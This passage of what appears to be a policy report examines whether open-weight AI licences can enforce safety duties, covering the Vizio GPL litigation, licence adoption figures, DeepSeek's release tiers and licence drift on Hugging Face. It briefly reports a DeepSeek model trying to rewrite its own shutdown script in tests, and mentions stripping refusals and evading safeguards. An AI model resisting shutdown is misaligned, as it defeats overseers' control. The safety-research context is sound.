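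The best evidence for Vizio comes from the free-software movement. A web page that Vizio attributed to the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, said that copyright holders have the power to enforce it. Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy had once written much the same. Leal gave these statements little weight in 2023, mostly because Vizio had not presented them in admissible form. In March 2024, however, the Orange County Superior Court refused to decide the question in the Conservancy's favour without a trial. A tentative ruling of December 2025, quoted by readers of the Linux news site LWN in *Is the contract restricted to the buyers* (2026), explained that the foundation's conflicting statements had left the parties' intentions in dispute.

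That tentative ruling also favoured the Conservancy on one issue, as Leal was inclined to hold that Vizio owed it the source code for a particular television, heise online reported. But her ruling of 17 February 2026 left both of the Conservancy's arguments for trial, according to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts. One is the third-party claim. The other is that Vizio made a direct promise, because a menu on its televisions offered the source code on request and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. The parties dispute when this happened and who made the request.

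The trial has been delayed more than once. In January 2024 DLA Piper expected it to begin in the first quarter of that year. The court later set it for 12 January 2026 but took it off the calendar a few days before, as Kühn complained in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026). Software Freedom Conservancy then listed the trial for 10 to 19 August, according to Noah Washington's report for the car site Torque News. By early September the Conservancy's case page gave the date only as "late 2026", which suggests another postponement.

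### Duties that a licence does not spell out

Vizio won a narrower point on 23 December 2025, when the court ruled that GPL version 2 did not oblige the company to give people what they would need to install modified software on their televisions and keep the televisions working properly. The Conservancy had relied on version 2's definition of source code, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation".

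In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), Judge Leal of the Orange County Superior Court found the licence unambiguous. Vizio must provide the code so that people can change it and use it in other applications, but it need not let them reinstall it on the television. Leal reasoned that the drafters could easily have written such a duty if they had wanted one. She also refused to treat the duty as implied, because California courts add unwritten terms to a contract only when they are obviously necessary.

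The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that it had never asked for this. In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), it said that no version of the GPL promises that a device will "continue to function properly" after someone modifies it. It still believes that buyers are owed the installation scripts. The ruling's scope is uncertain because of the dispute over what Vizio had asked, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

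Even so, the ruling makes it harder to argue that a licence contains a preservation duty it does not mention. A developer might argue that OpenRAIL-M's bans on harmful use would be pointless if modifiers could remove the refusals that help to prevent it. Leal rejected a similar argument from purpose, and the developer's argument would have less support in the text, because the GPL at least mentions installation and OpenRAIL-M doesn't mention refusals. GPL version 3 shows the safer method. Its drafters wanted people to be able to install modified software on consumer devices, so they wrote an express duty to supply the necessary keys and instructions. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) cautions that judges in other jurisdictions may be more willing to imply terms.

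### What third-party rights could do for people harmed by a model

If the Conservancy wins, lawyers will probably try the same theory with AI licences. Suppose someone uses a model released under OpenRAIL-M to impersonate a man without his consent, which the licence forbids. The man is not a party to the licence, so he would have to meet the three requirements in *Goonewardene* to enforce it.

He clearly benefits from a ban on impersonation. He could argue that protecting people like him was a motivating purpose of the ban, though the defendant might answer that the developer mainly wanted to protect its own reputation. The last requirement would be the hardest to meet, because OpenRAIL-M contains no promise to the people its bans protect, whereas the GPL requires distributors to offer something to third parties. But Leal's point about incentives applies even more strongly to a model developer,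 which gains little from suing a stranger over harm to someone else.

The man would also need a contract to enforce. If the impersonator got the model from a page that displayed no licence, there may have been no agreement. And a developer can exclude such claims, as Black Forest Labs does in its current non-commercial licence.

The remedy is also a difficulty. Vizio can comply with an order to supply source code at any time, but someone who has already been impersonated usually wants compensation or the removal of the material, and may be able to get both under privacy or defamation law without relying on a licence. Third-party rights would be more useful where general law provides nothing, for instance if they let people at risk demand that a company switch on a filter the licence requires. They would let people demand the repair of a model's refusals only if the licence included a duty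 to restore them.

### Whether recipients can strip added restrictions

Section 7 of GPL version 3 seems to let recipients remove a safety duty that a developer adds to the licence, but litigation by the database company Neo4j has cast doubt on that reading.

In 2018 Neo4j released a version of its database under the Affero GPL with an added term, the Commons Clause, that barred people from selling the software. John Mark Suhy, a former business partner, promoted a version from which others had removed the clause. Neo4j sued, and the defendants argued that section 7 of the Affero GPL allowed the removal. A federal district court in California held that section 7 lets recipients remove restrictions added by someone who passes the software on, but not those that the copyright owner imposed from the start. The Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction in 2022, in an unpublished decision that does not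 bind later courts. After a trial, the district court ordered Suhy and his companies in July 2024 to pay $597,000, and Suhy appealed.

Free-software groups object that this lets a company use the GPL's name while denying users the freedoms the GPL is meant to protect. If this reading survives, a developer that owned the copyright in its model could add a preservation duty to the Affero GPL, and recipients could not simply delete it. They would still have trouble merging the model with someone else's GPL model, because the other owner would not have agreed to the extra duty. As in *Artifex*, the claimant sold commercial licences, so it could show lost sales.

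### Cases about AI models

There has been very little litigation over model licences. Henderson and Lemley reported in late 2024 that no model creator appeared to have sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen credentials to get into its hosted AI service and evade the safeguards on its image generator. The weights were on Microsoft's own servers, and it relied largely on computer-misuse and other federal statutes. Such claims would be of little use to the developer of an open-weight model, because someone who lawfully downloads the model and removes its safeguards at home does not break into anyone's system.

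In *People v. Sol Ecom*, a public authority acted against the misuse of modified open models without relying on a licence. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that let visitors turn photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The city alleged that the operators used versions of open-source image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, that people had adapted for pornography. It sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek civil penalties and injunctions against business practices that break other laws, including those on intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

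By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business. The city did not have to prove that anyone had copyright in the weights, that the operators had accepted a licence, or that the developer had suffered a loss, each of which would have been an obstacle for the developer. But this approach works only when a law forbids the conduct and the authority can identify the defendants. The city could not have used it against someone who published a model with weakened refusals but broke no law. It also acted only after the sites had drawn millions of visitors.

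### Compliance without lawsuits

Defenders of copyleft can fairly say that lawsuits understate its effect. Moglen wrote in 2001 that he had enforced the GPL dozens of times over nearly ten years without going to court. Violators usually chose to publish their source code rather than lose the right to ship a product. Many companies avoid such disputes because their lawyers check which licences apply before release. DLA Piper and Baker Botts used the Vizio rulings to urge clients to track the open-source software they use.

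Some of this should carry over to model licences. A company that sells a chatbot to banks might keep a safeguard because its customers' lawyers have read the licence. But private pressure on GPL violators worked largely because a lawsuit could stop them from selling the product, and it can fail when a company isn't afraid of being sued. In the Vizio dispute, the Conservancy sent the company six detailed technical reports and then six follow-up messages that nobody answered. An anonymous hobbyist who publishes a model for fun has even less reason to reply. The absence of lawsuits over model licences could mean that people comply, but it could equally mean that developers don't look for violations or don't think they would win.

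A large part of the difference is that copyleft violations are easier to prove than forbidden uses of a model. The Conservancy's staff investigated Vizio by buying televisions from ordinary shops, looking for the source code and trying to compile what Vizio sent, so the product itself was the evidence. A developer trying to prove a forbidden use has to find out what someone did with the model, often on a private computer, and then connect the harmful output to that model and that person. San Francisco could do this because the websites advertised what they did.

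Source disclosure can also be hard to verify. Heise online points out that if buyers cannot install the published code on a locked television, they may never learn whether it is the code the television runs. The same problem would arise if a company published safety tests for one version of a model and ran another on its servers.

A licensor could still make some breaches easy to detect, as the GPL does, by requiring everyone who publishes a modified model to include a file with the results of a named safety test. Anyone could see if the file was missing, as the Conservancy saw that its television came without source code. If the file was there, a sceptic could download the model and repeat the test, but a court would still need a standard for deciding how large a drop in refusals counts as a breach.

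## Which licences developers choose for open-weight models

Developers have rarely gone to court over model licences, but many still include use restrictions in them. The number of restricted models on Hugging Face has kept growing, but the number of permissively licensed models has grown much faster, so the restricted share of licensed models fell by about half between January 2024 and 2025. Several large developers that once restricted use no longer do so for their newest open models.

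### Use restrictions since 2022

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found RAIL licences on 209 Hugging Face repositories (1 per cent) in September 2022. The number rose to 4,035 (10 per cent) in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24.0 per cent of the 174,163 repositories that had a licence. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1 per cent.

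These figures probably overstate how many developers decided independently to restrict use. Image generators were the most common type of model under such licences, and McDuff and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion. Because its licence required every derivative to keep the restrictions, one decision by its developers could account for thousands of later repositories. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face also promoted licensing as a way to govern models.

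*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had licences. It reports that 12.1 per cent used RAIL licences and 61.5 per cent used open-source licences such as MIT, Apache and the GPL. These must be shares of the licensed repositories, since 61.5 per cent of 1.7 million is more than the number with any licence. RAIL licences therefore covered about 79,000 repositories, nearly twice as many as in January 2024.

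The share probably fell slightly more than these figures show, because the definition of RAIL changed between the studies. The 2024 study counted 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately from RAIL, while the 2025 study treats any licence with behavioural-use clauses as RAIL, including the Llama and Gemma terms. Adding the Llama 2 repositories to the 2024 figure puts licences with use restrictions at 26 per cent of licensed repositories in January 2024, but only about 7 per cent of the net growth since then. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models under these licences but not of their share.

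### Counting repositories, top models and downloads

A count of repositories mostly reflects the choices of uploaders, many of whom republish someone else's model in a different format. In May 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. Almost 70 per cent had no licence. Among the rest, Apache 2.0 was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. RedMonk took the declared licences at face value, so a model trained using Llama but labelled Apache counted as Apache.

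Counting only popular models excludes most abandoned experiments and gives more weight to large developers. Chae and colleagues found that, of the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026, 85 per cent had a licence, 61.4 per cent had a permissive one, and 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy. Use policies therefore applied to about a quarter of the licensed models in this group, roughly twice the share McDuff and colleagues found across the whole hub.

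Two of Chae and colleagues' classification choices affect these results. They did not count Alibaba's separate usage policy for Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a use policy to about 40 per cent. They also counted ten models under NVIDIA's open licence as permissive, although some versions of that licence penalised people who weakened a guardrail. None of these studies has a separate category for licences that require safeguards to be kept.

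Download counts better reflect what people use. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, but automatic downloads still distort the totals. The popular software vLLM, for example, fetches one small, old Meta model whenever its developers run their tests.

Yearly download figures from Longpre and colleagues show no shift from open-use licences to licences with use policies since 2023. Models with use policies received 14.5 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 9.7 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, while the open-use share went from 54.1 per cent in 2023 to 55.1 per cent in 2025. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless write that open-use licences are declining and being replaced mainly by licences with use policies, which also seems to contradict the repository counts. They may be referring to the whole period since 2020, because licences with use policies hardly existed before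 2022.

Models with no documented licence accounted for about 30 per cent of downloads in both 2023 and 2025. Excluding those models, the share of downloads that went to models with use policies fell from about 21 per cent to 14 per cent. Use restrictions have become less common since their early peak, whether measured by repositories or by downloads, though they remain more common among the most popular models.

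| Date | What was counted | With use restrictions | Permissive or open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0% RAIL; 26% with Llama 2 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
| 2025 | About 650,000 licensed repositories | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| 2023 | Downloads | 14.5% | 54.1% |
| 2025 | Downloads | 9.7% | 55.1% |
| January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | 21.2% | 61.4% |
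| May 2026 | Almost 1 million licensed models | OpenRAIL third most common | More than two thirds OSI-approved |

### Developers that changed their terms

DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions in December 2024, then released R1 under the MIT licence the following month. By December 2026 it was publishing its weights mainly under MIT, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Google chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, as did Meta for the open model it released in August 2026. The 2025 RAIL count included all three companies' older terms, so later counts may show a further fall as people replace those models.

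The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive licence to cover a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. In a census dated 31 August 2026, the project behind the licence found 48 groups of releases using it, from 12 publishers (OpenMDW, 2026). NVIDIA, which had already dropped its guardrail clause from newer licences, accounted for 30 of the groups. The other publishers included Arcee AI, which had moved its Trinity language models to OpenMDW, and Poolside, which had used it for its Laguna 2.1 coding models.

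The project has an interest in showing that its licence is popular, but its method is stricter than counting repositories. It excluded mirrors and other people's quantized copies, and counted a model only if it could tie the weights themselves to the licence. It also left out NVIDIA's earlier models unless they carried the licence themselves. A similar census of original releases under all licences would be the best evidence of which licences developers want.

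Some developers have moved the other way. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion began with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then returned to a RAIL licence. Kimi and Mistral have released some models under a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk considers neither MIT nor open source. Longpre and colleagues also found that models whose licences require attribution rose from 0.2 per cent of downloads before 2023 to 3.0 per cent in 2025. Developers still attach conditions, but the ones becoming more common often protect their credit or revenue.

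### Why developers move to permissive licences

Use restrictions differ from licence to licence. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their wording and their other bans varied. A developer who combines several models has to read each licence and work out whether the terms are compatible. One adopter interviewed for the study said it was difficult for people to know the difference "between license A and B".

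Customers' legal costs also give developers a reason to choose permissive licences. OpenMDW argues that a company evaluating hundreds or thousands of AI components benefits from a licence it recognises. Any widely used standard licence could provide that benefit, including a RAIL licence. But a RAIL licence would cost more to follow than Apache 2.0, because a company also has to bind its customers to the bans. Its lawyers might reasonably prefer an Apache model even if nobody ever enforced the bans.

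The OSI objects to use restrictions in principle. Its Open Source Definition forbids licences to discriminate against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans surveillance or medical advice can't qualify as open source. The rule follows from the free-software principle that people should be able to run a program for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues say the spread of behavioural-use licences is partly why the OSI began work on a separate definition of open-source AI.

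Apache 2.0 may attract developers mainly because companies already know it. Developers probably don't choose permissive licences just to earn the open-source label, because the OSI's AI definition also requires detailed information about training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required data recipe. Use restrictions also have some official support. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models but wants licences that do not allow unethical uses.

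Competition is another plausible reason that Google and Meta dropped their bans from newer models in 2026. Chinese models had become popular by then. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers overtook American ones, with 17.1 per cent of downloads against 15.8 per cent, and DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for about 14 per cent. Developers who can get a strong Chinese model under MIT or Apache have less reason to accept Google's or Meta's bans. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is indirect and does not show that competition caused the change.

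McDuff and colleagues suggest that legal uncertainty also affects which licence developers choose, because clauses restricting use are not standardised and courts have not tested them. A developer that doubts it can enforce a ban may see little reason to impose the burden of complying on every user.

### The case for standard clauses

McDuff and colleagues think some of these problems could be solved by "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a common set of clauses and add others where their field needs them. Their 2024 study drew on interviews with four researchers and developers who had used responsible-AI licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Others suggested a questionnaire or template that could produce a licence for them.

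McDuff and colleagues put such a tool online in March 2024. Users chose what to license (a model, source code or an application) and whether to allow open, proprietary or research-only use. The tool then added ten compulsory clauses and offered fifteen optional ones. By 16 May 2025 people had created 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests.

More than half of these licences covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which behavioural-use licences had rarely covered before. Research-only licences were the most popular type. About half of users changed the selection of clauses, and on average users chose more restrictions for models than for code. The most common bans concerned deception, lawbreaking and malware, but compulsory clauses appeared in every licence, so their frequency is weak evidence of what users wanted. Users were least likely to choose bans on activities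 that risked death or injury. McDuff and colleagues think this is because it is harder to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

The results show that some developers will use a standard set of clauses if choosing them is easy, but not that standardisation would reverse the move to permissive licences. 308 is far fewer than the tens of thousands of models that already had use restrictions, and a developer can create a licence without anyone adopting the model. The tool also offered only restrictions on use, so someone who wanted a duty to keep a model's refusals would have had to write it themselves.

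The stronger argument for standard clauses is that they would make existing restrictions easier to find and compare. Software can identify restrictions more easily when their wording is similar, and McDuff and colleagues expect a recent standard from the engineering association IEEE to make the clauses more consistent. Chae and colleagues propose that developers write standard use policies into licences designed for open-weight models, so that the policy and the licence no longer conflict.

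### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek has responded to the same risk by deciding more carefully which weights to publish. On 3 December 2026 it posted a summary of a new risk policy that requires separate approval for downloadable weights and hosted services. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

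In each of the four areas, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety assessments.
- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must do further risk analysis and apply mitigations first.
- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

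*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve any release of weights at L2 or above. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts.

DeepSeek also has to test models intended for open release without the safeguards it runs on its own service, because people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. In a recent evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews. But testing without filters does not show how a model will behave after someone has fine-tuned it to remove its refusals.

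A release condition doesn't depend on copyright, notice or a court, and it applies before anyone has a copy to modify. But it gives DeepSeek no control over a model after release. The limit for L1 also rises whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. A DeepSeek model could then move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, on the reasoning that it would add little to what people could already download.

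The policy's status was unclear soon after its publication. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December. Users had saved copies. A company can change or abandon an internal release policy at any time, but it can't withdraw an MIT licence from people who already have the weights.

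## Whether licence terms survive on model hubs

A licence's terms reach later users only if the people who modify and republish the model pass them on. Several research teams have tested whether they do by comparing a model's licence label with the label on anything built from it. Licence drift is any change between the two labels, lawful or not.

About one in seven derivative models has a different licence label from its parent. Licence terms appear to be lost much more often when software developers build a model into an application, where licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama, hardly ever reappear. But many of these changes break no rule, and the audits can only partly distinguish lawful changes from breaches.

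### From one model to the next

The step from a model to its derivative matters most for safety duties, because that is where people change how the model behaves. Laufer and colleagues studied this step using metadata from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Among 320,065 parent-derivative pairs, 14.98 per cent had different licences. They ranked the common licences to fit the direction of these changes as closely as possible, and 84 per cent of the changes went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. The Gemma terms ranked first, followed by two Llama licences and two OpenRAIL licences, with MIT and Apache 2.0 lower down.

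When the licence label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither licence contains Google's use restrictions, so the uploaders broke Google's terms unless they included them somewhere else. Laufer and colleagues describe licence changes in general as "often in violation" of the original terms.

The 15 per cent figure is not a rate of violations, because it includes changes from MIT to Apache 2.0, which make little practical difference, and changes from Apache 2.0 to a stricter licence, which Apache 2.0 allows.

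Lawful changes were common in an earlier study by Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*. They examined 274,104 parent-child pairs and found licence differences in 24 per cent. This rate is higher mainly because they also counted missing labels. In 7 per cent of pairs only the parent had a licence, and in 4 per cent only the derivative did. In the other 13 per cent, both had licences but shared none. The most common switch in that group, with 11,001 cases, was from a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use to Apache 2.0, which allows it. This switch probably breaks the parent's licence. The second most common, with 7,427 cases, was the reverse, which probably doesn't.

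In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They collected 317,133 language models, 188,976 of them without licence information, and checked the licences along each line of descent against a set of rules. One rule flags cases where the parent has a RAIL licence and the child has any other kind, since the child's licence would omit the use restrictions. The test is reasonable, although a custom licence could lawfully include the restrictions.

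The RAIL rule accounted for 5.3 per cent of the incompatibilities they found. A similar rule, for derivatives of Llama or Gemma released under a licence not written for AI, accounted for 19.3 per cent. In the largest group, at 44.7 per cent, a non-commercial licence was followed by one that allows commercial use.

Ajibode and colleagues also report that 34.8 per cent of licence patterns were incompatible, but the share of models with an incompatible licence is probably much lower. A pattern is a distinct sequence of licences, such as Llama 3 followed by Apache 2.0, and it counts once however many models follow it. One of the 250 patterns, Apache 2.0 from start to finish, covered 59 per cent of the lines of descent.

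Drift also depends on how people modify a model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* reports licence drift in 8 per cent of fine-tuning links, but no licence label on 57 per cent of adapters. Adapters made up a third of the links between models in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, a 2025 presentation by Duan, Du and colleagues.

### From a model to an application

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no known licence. Among the other 87,639, 95.1 per cent of the chains that began with a permissive licence also ended with one. For each category of licence with stronger obligations, less than 7 per cent of chains ended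 with the category they began with.

That last figure describes what happens to a dataset's licence, and it is unsettled whether that licence binds a model trained on the dataset. The step from model to application is more relevant to model developers. Licences written for AI models reappeared in only 4.2 per cent of those steps, and in 78 per cent the application had a permissive licence instead. BigCode released its code-generating model StarCoder with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence did not carry StarCoder's kind of licence.

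*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study by the same group, examined 362,424 links between models and applications and classified 35.5 per cent of them as violations. In 85 per cent of the violations, an application under a permissive licence used a model under an AI-specific one. Only 0.4 per cent of AI-specific licences carried over from the model to the application.

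The headline figures differ mostly because they measure different things:

| Figure | Study | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | 2025 | Violations as a share of all links from models to applications, including links from permissively licensed models |
| 0.4% | 2025 | How often an AI-specific licence on a model reappeared in the application |
| 4.2% | 2026 | The same, but only for models that declare their training data |
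| Under 7% | 2026 | How often any one kind of non-permissive licence on a dataset reappeared in the application |

The gap between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent probably comes from differences in the samples. The 2026 study left out models with undisclosed training data and counted chains, so a model trained on several datasets could appear several times.

The violation rate also depends on the rules used to judge compatibility. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the same links, the rate fell from 35.5 to 3.2 per cent, and with a table from an earlier academic study it fell to 1.1 per cent. They argue that conventional tables miss violations because they were written for ordinary software and do not account for use restrictions. That is a good reason to prefer the higher figure, but most of it then depends on how the researchers interpreted a few AI-specific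 licences.

### What a changed label proves

The 95.1 per cent survival rate for permissive licences is weak evidence that anyone carries their terms forward. In the 2025 study, about 91 per cent of the licences found in applications were permissive. If application developers ignored the model's licence and picked their usual one, a permissive licence would still seem to survive about nine times out of ten. An AI-specific licence would seem to disappear, because only 0.2 per cent of the applications' licences were of that kind.

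Copyleft licences survive more often than chance would predict. They made up 6 per cent of the licences found in applications, but Jewitt and colleagues found that they survived 39 per cent of the steps from a copyleft model to an application. Some developers may have chosen a copyleft licence because the model had one, while others may already have been running copyleft projects and preferred models with matching licences.

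An application can often lawfully carry a different licence from its model, since OpenRAIL-M lets distributors choose their own licence if they pass on the use restrictions. An application with MIT-licensed code and a separate file containing the model's terms could comply. The 2025 study scanned all the licence and notice files in each application, so it should have found many of these separate files if they existed. The 0.4 per cent result suggests that developers rarely include them.

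Application developers may not always need to pass on a model's licence terms. Both studies identified applications by searching for code that loads a model by name. Such code can download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so the developer may never publish a copy of the model. A developer who shares only the code has a good argument that they distributed nothing covered by the model's licence. The user gets the weights from a page where the original licence may still appear.

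A company that runs the application as an online service has a weaker argument, because OpenRAIL-M treats hosting a model as distribution. But the company would normally put the restrictions in its customer terms, so the audits, which were based on licences in GitHub files, could have missed its compliance.

A matching label also doesn't prove compliance. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama 3". Stalnaker and colleagues found 3,335 models labelled with that licence, but only 473 had names starting with "llama3". That count may be too low, because it could miss names that begin "Llama-3", but only 73 per cent of the models had "llama" anywhere in their names.

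Licence labels are even weaker evidence of whether people obey use bans. The 314 applications without StarCoder's terms may never have been used to write malware, and someone could use one of the seven that kept the terms to write it.

The samples are also unusual. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training data. Jewitt and colleagues needed that information to build their chains, and they say they cannot tell whether models that disclose their data comply more or less often than the rest. The model-to-model studies have better coverage because 29.6 per cent of models name a parent. But someone who removes a licence on purpose has a reason to leave out the parent too, and those studies would then miss the change.

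The licences that come closest to imposing a safety duty are especially hard to track. Hugging Face gives uploaders a list of common licences and an "other" option for the rest. In February 2025 Stalnaker and colleagues examined the 10,000 most downloaded models marked "other" and found that 12 per cent named the FLUX non-commercial licence. Black Forest Labs added its filter duty to that licence a few months later. Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 study counts "other" as unknown, so a modifier who correctly passed on the FLUX terms under that label would look the same in its data as one who gave no licence. This could affect many models, since Laufer and colleagues found that FLUX.1 [dev] had more direct descendants than any other model on the site.

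If a model loses its licence label, duties backed by copyright still apply, though later users may be free of duties that rest only on contract. Either way, people who never see the terms are unlikely to comply. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of ai-gradio, an application that uses a language model called SOLAR. SOLAR's licence forbids commercial use, but ai-gradio declares no licence, so a business that finds it on GitHub gets no warning of the restriction.

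### Labels without licence texts

A notice is the easiest kind of term to pass on, but model developers often fail to supply one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Only 3.2 per cent came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications in the same audit. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent publishers, only seven had both.

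The audit calls the other models non-compliant, which is too harsh on the original developers. A developer who owns a model cannot breach their own licence by forgetting to attach it, and an "Apache 2.0" label is decent evidence that they meant to give permission. Anyone can find the standard text online. The missing copyright notice is a bigger problem, because a later user cannot reproduce one the developer never wrote.

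Later users rarely passed on the copyright notice, even when the original developer had fully documented the model. The audit followed 2,104 links from such models to applications, and the application included the model's notice in 5.75 per cent of them. As before, some of those applications may have contained no copy of the model and so needed no notice. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on a safety duty through licence terms, because testing a model's refusals takes much longer than copying a notice.

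### Why terms get lost

The hub's design partly explains why models often lack a licence file. GitHub developers usually keep the licence in a separate file, which people usually copy along with the project. Hugging Face asks uploaders to enter the licence in the model card, the page that describes the model. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 93 per cent of models had no licence file, compared with 40 per cent of applications.

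Someone who publishes a derivative therefore has to enter the licence again, and often doesn't write the card by hand. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The phrase appeared only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software wrote their cards. If that software leaves the licence blank, it could explain why so many adapters have no licence label. A derivative's card was also about half as long as its parent's on average, so other warnings may be lost too.

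Uploaders who do fill in the licence field make mistakes. Stalnaker and colleagues found 269 models marked "other" whose uploaders had typed in "llama3", although Hugging Face's list already included that licence. For more than a third of the "other" models they checked, the metadata did not identify the licence. The site also let uploaders select two licences without specifying whether users must follow both or may choose one. Forty-eight models listed both Apache 2.0 and a non-commercial licence, and a business that assumed it could choose Apache 2.0 might breach the non-commercial licence.

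Even careful uploaders can be unsure what to do. TheBloke, who publishes compressed versions of other people's models, reposted a Llama 2 descendant whose creator had listed its licence as "other". TheBloke kept that label, added Meta's licence files and told users to treat both licences as applicable. TheBloke had asked Hugging Face how dual licensing should work, and reported that the company had no official position yet. This is one of the few documented cases of someone restoring terms that an earlier modifier had dropped.

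Duan and colleagues put more of the blame on the licences. Many developers publish models under licences written for software or creative works, which fit models poorly, and different licences can impose conflicting terms. The researchers add that mistakes are hard to fix later because nobody has a full list of what each model depends on.

They also list the legal doubts about copyright and agreement as arguments for ignoring model licences, although they reject those arguments. Some drift may therefore be deliberate, because some people doubt that the licence binds them. Laufer and colleagues suspect that many developers care more about openness than about the risk of enforcement. Metadata can't be used to tell deliberate drift from carelessness, so it can't show how much drift a better form would prevent.

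### How losses build up along a chain

Licence terms that usually survive one handover can still be lost over several. If each handover keeps the terms with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* handovers keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. Laufer and colleagues' 15 per cent rate of change gives a *p* of about 0.85, so the original licence would survive two handovers 72 per cent of the time, three 61 per cent, and five 44 per cent.

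The example chain has two handovers between models, so the developer's licence would still be on the compressed model in about 72 per cent of such chains. If the company's application then kept the licence at the 4.2 per cent rate reported by Jewitt and colleagues, the licence would survive the whole chain about 3 per cent of the time. Most of the loss happens at the last step, where a missing label is also the weakest evidence of a breach.

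It is unrealistic to assume that handovers are independent. Some communities are probably more careful than others, which would help terms survive long chains. Suppose that in half of all chains everyone keeps the licence, and in the other half each person keeps it with probability 0.7. The average probability for a single handover is still 0.85, but the licence would survive five handovers in 58 per cent of chains, compared with 44 per cent under independence.

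The average could also overstate how often restrictive terms survive, because it includes many permissively licensed models whose derivatives had no reason to change licence. The rate would be much lower for adapters, since 57 per cent of them have no licence label.

Most chains of modification are short, so whether the terms survive the first handover usually matters more than how losses compound over later ones. Longpre and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. A developer would gain more by getting direct modifiers to keep the terms than by focusing on modifiers much further down the chain.

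### Tools for checking licences and carrying them along

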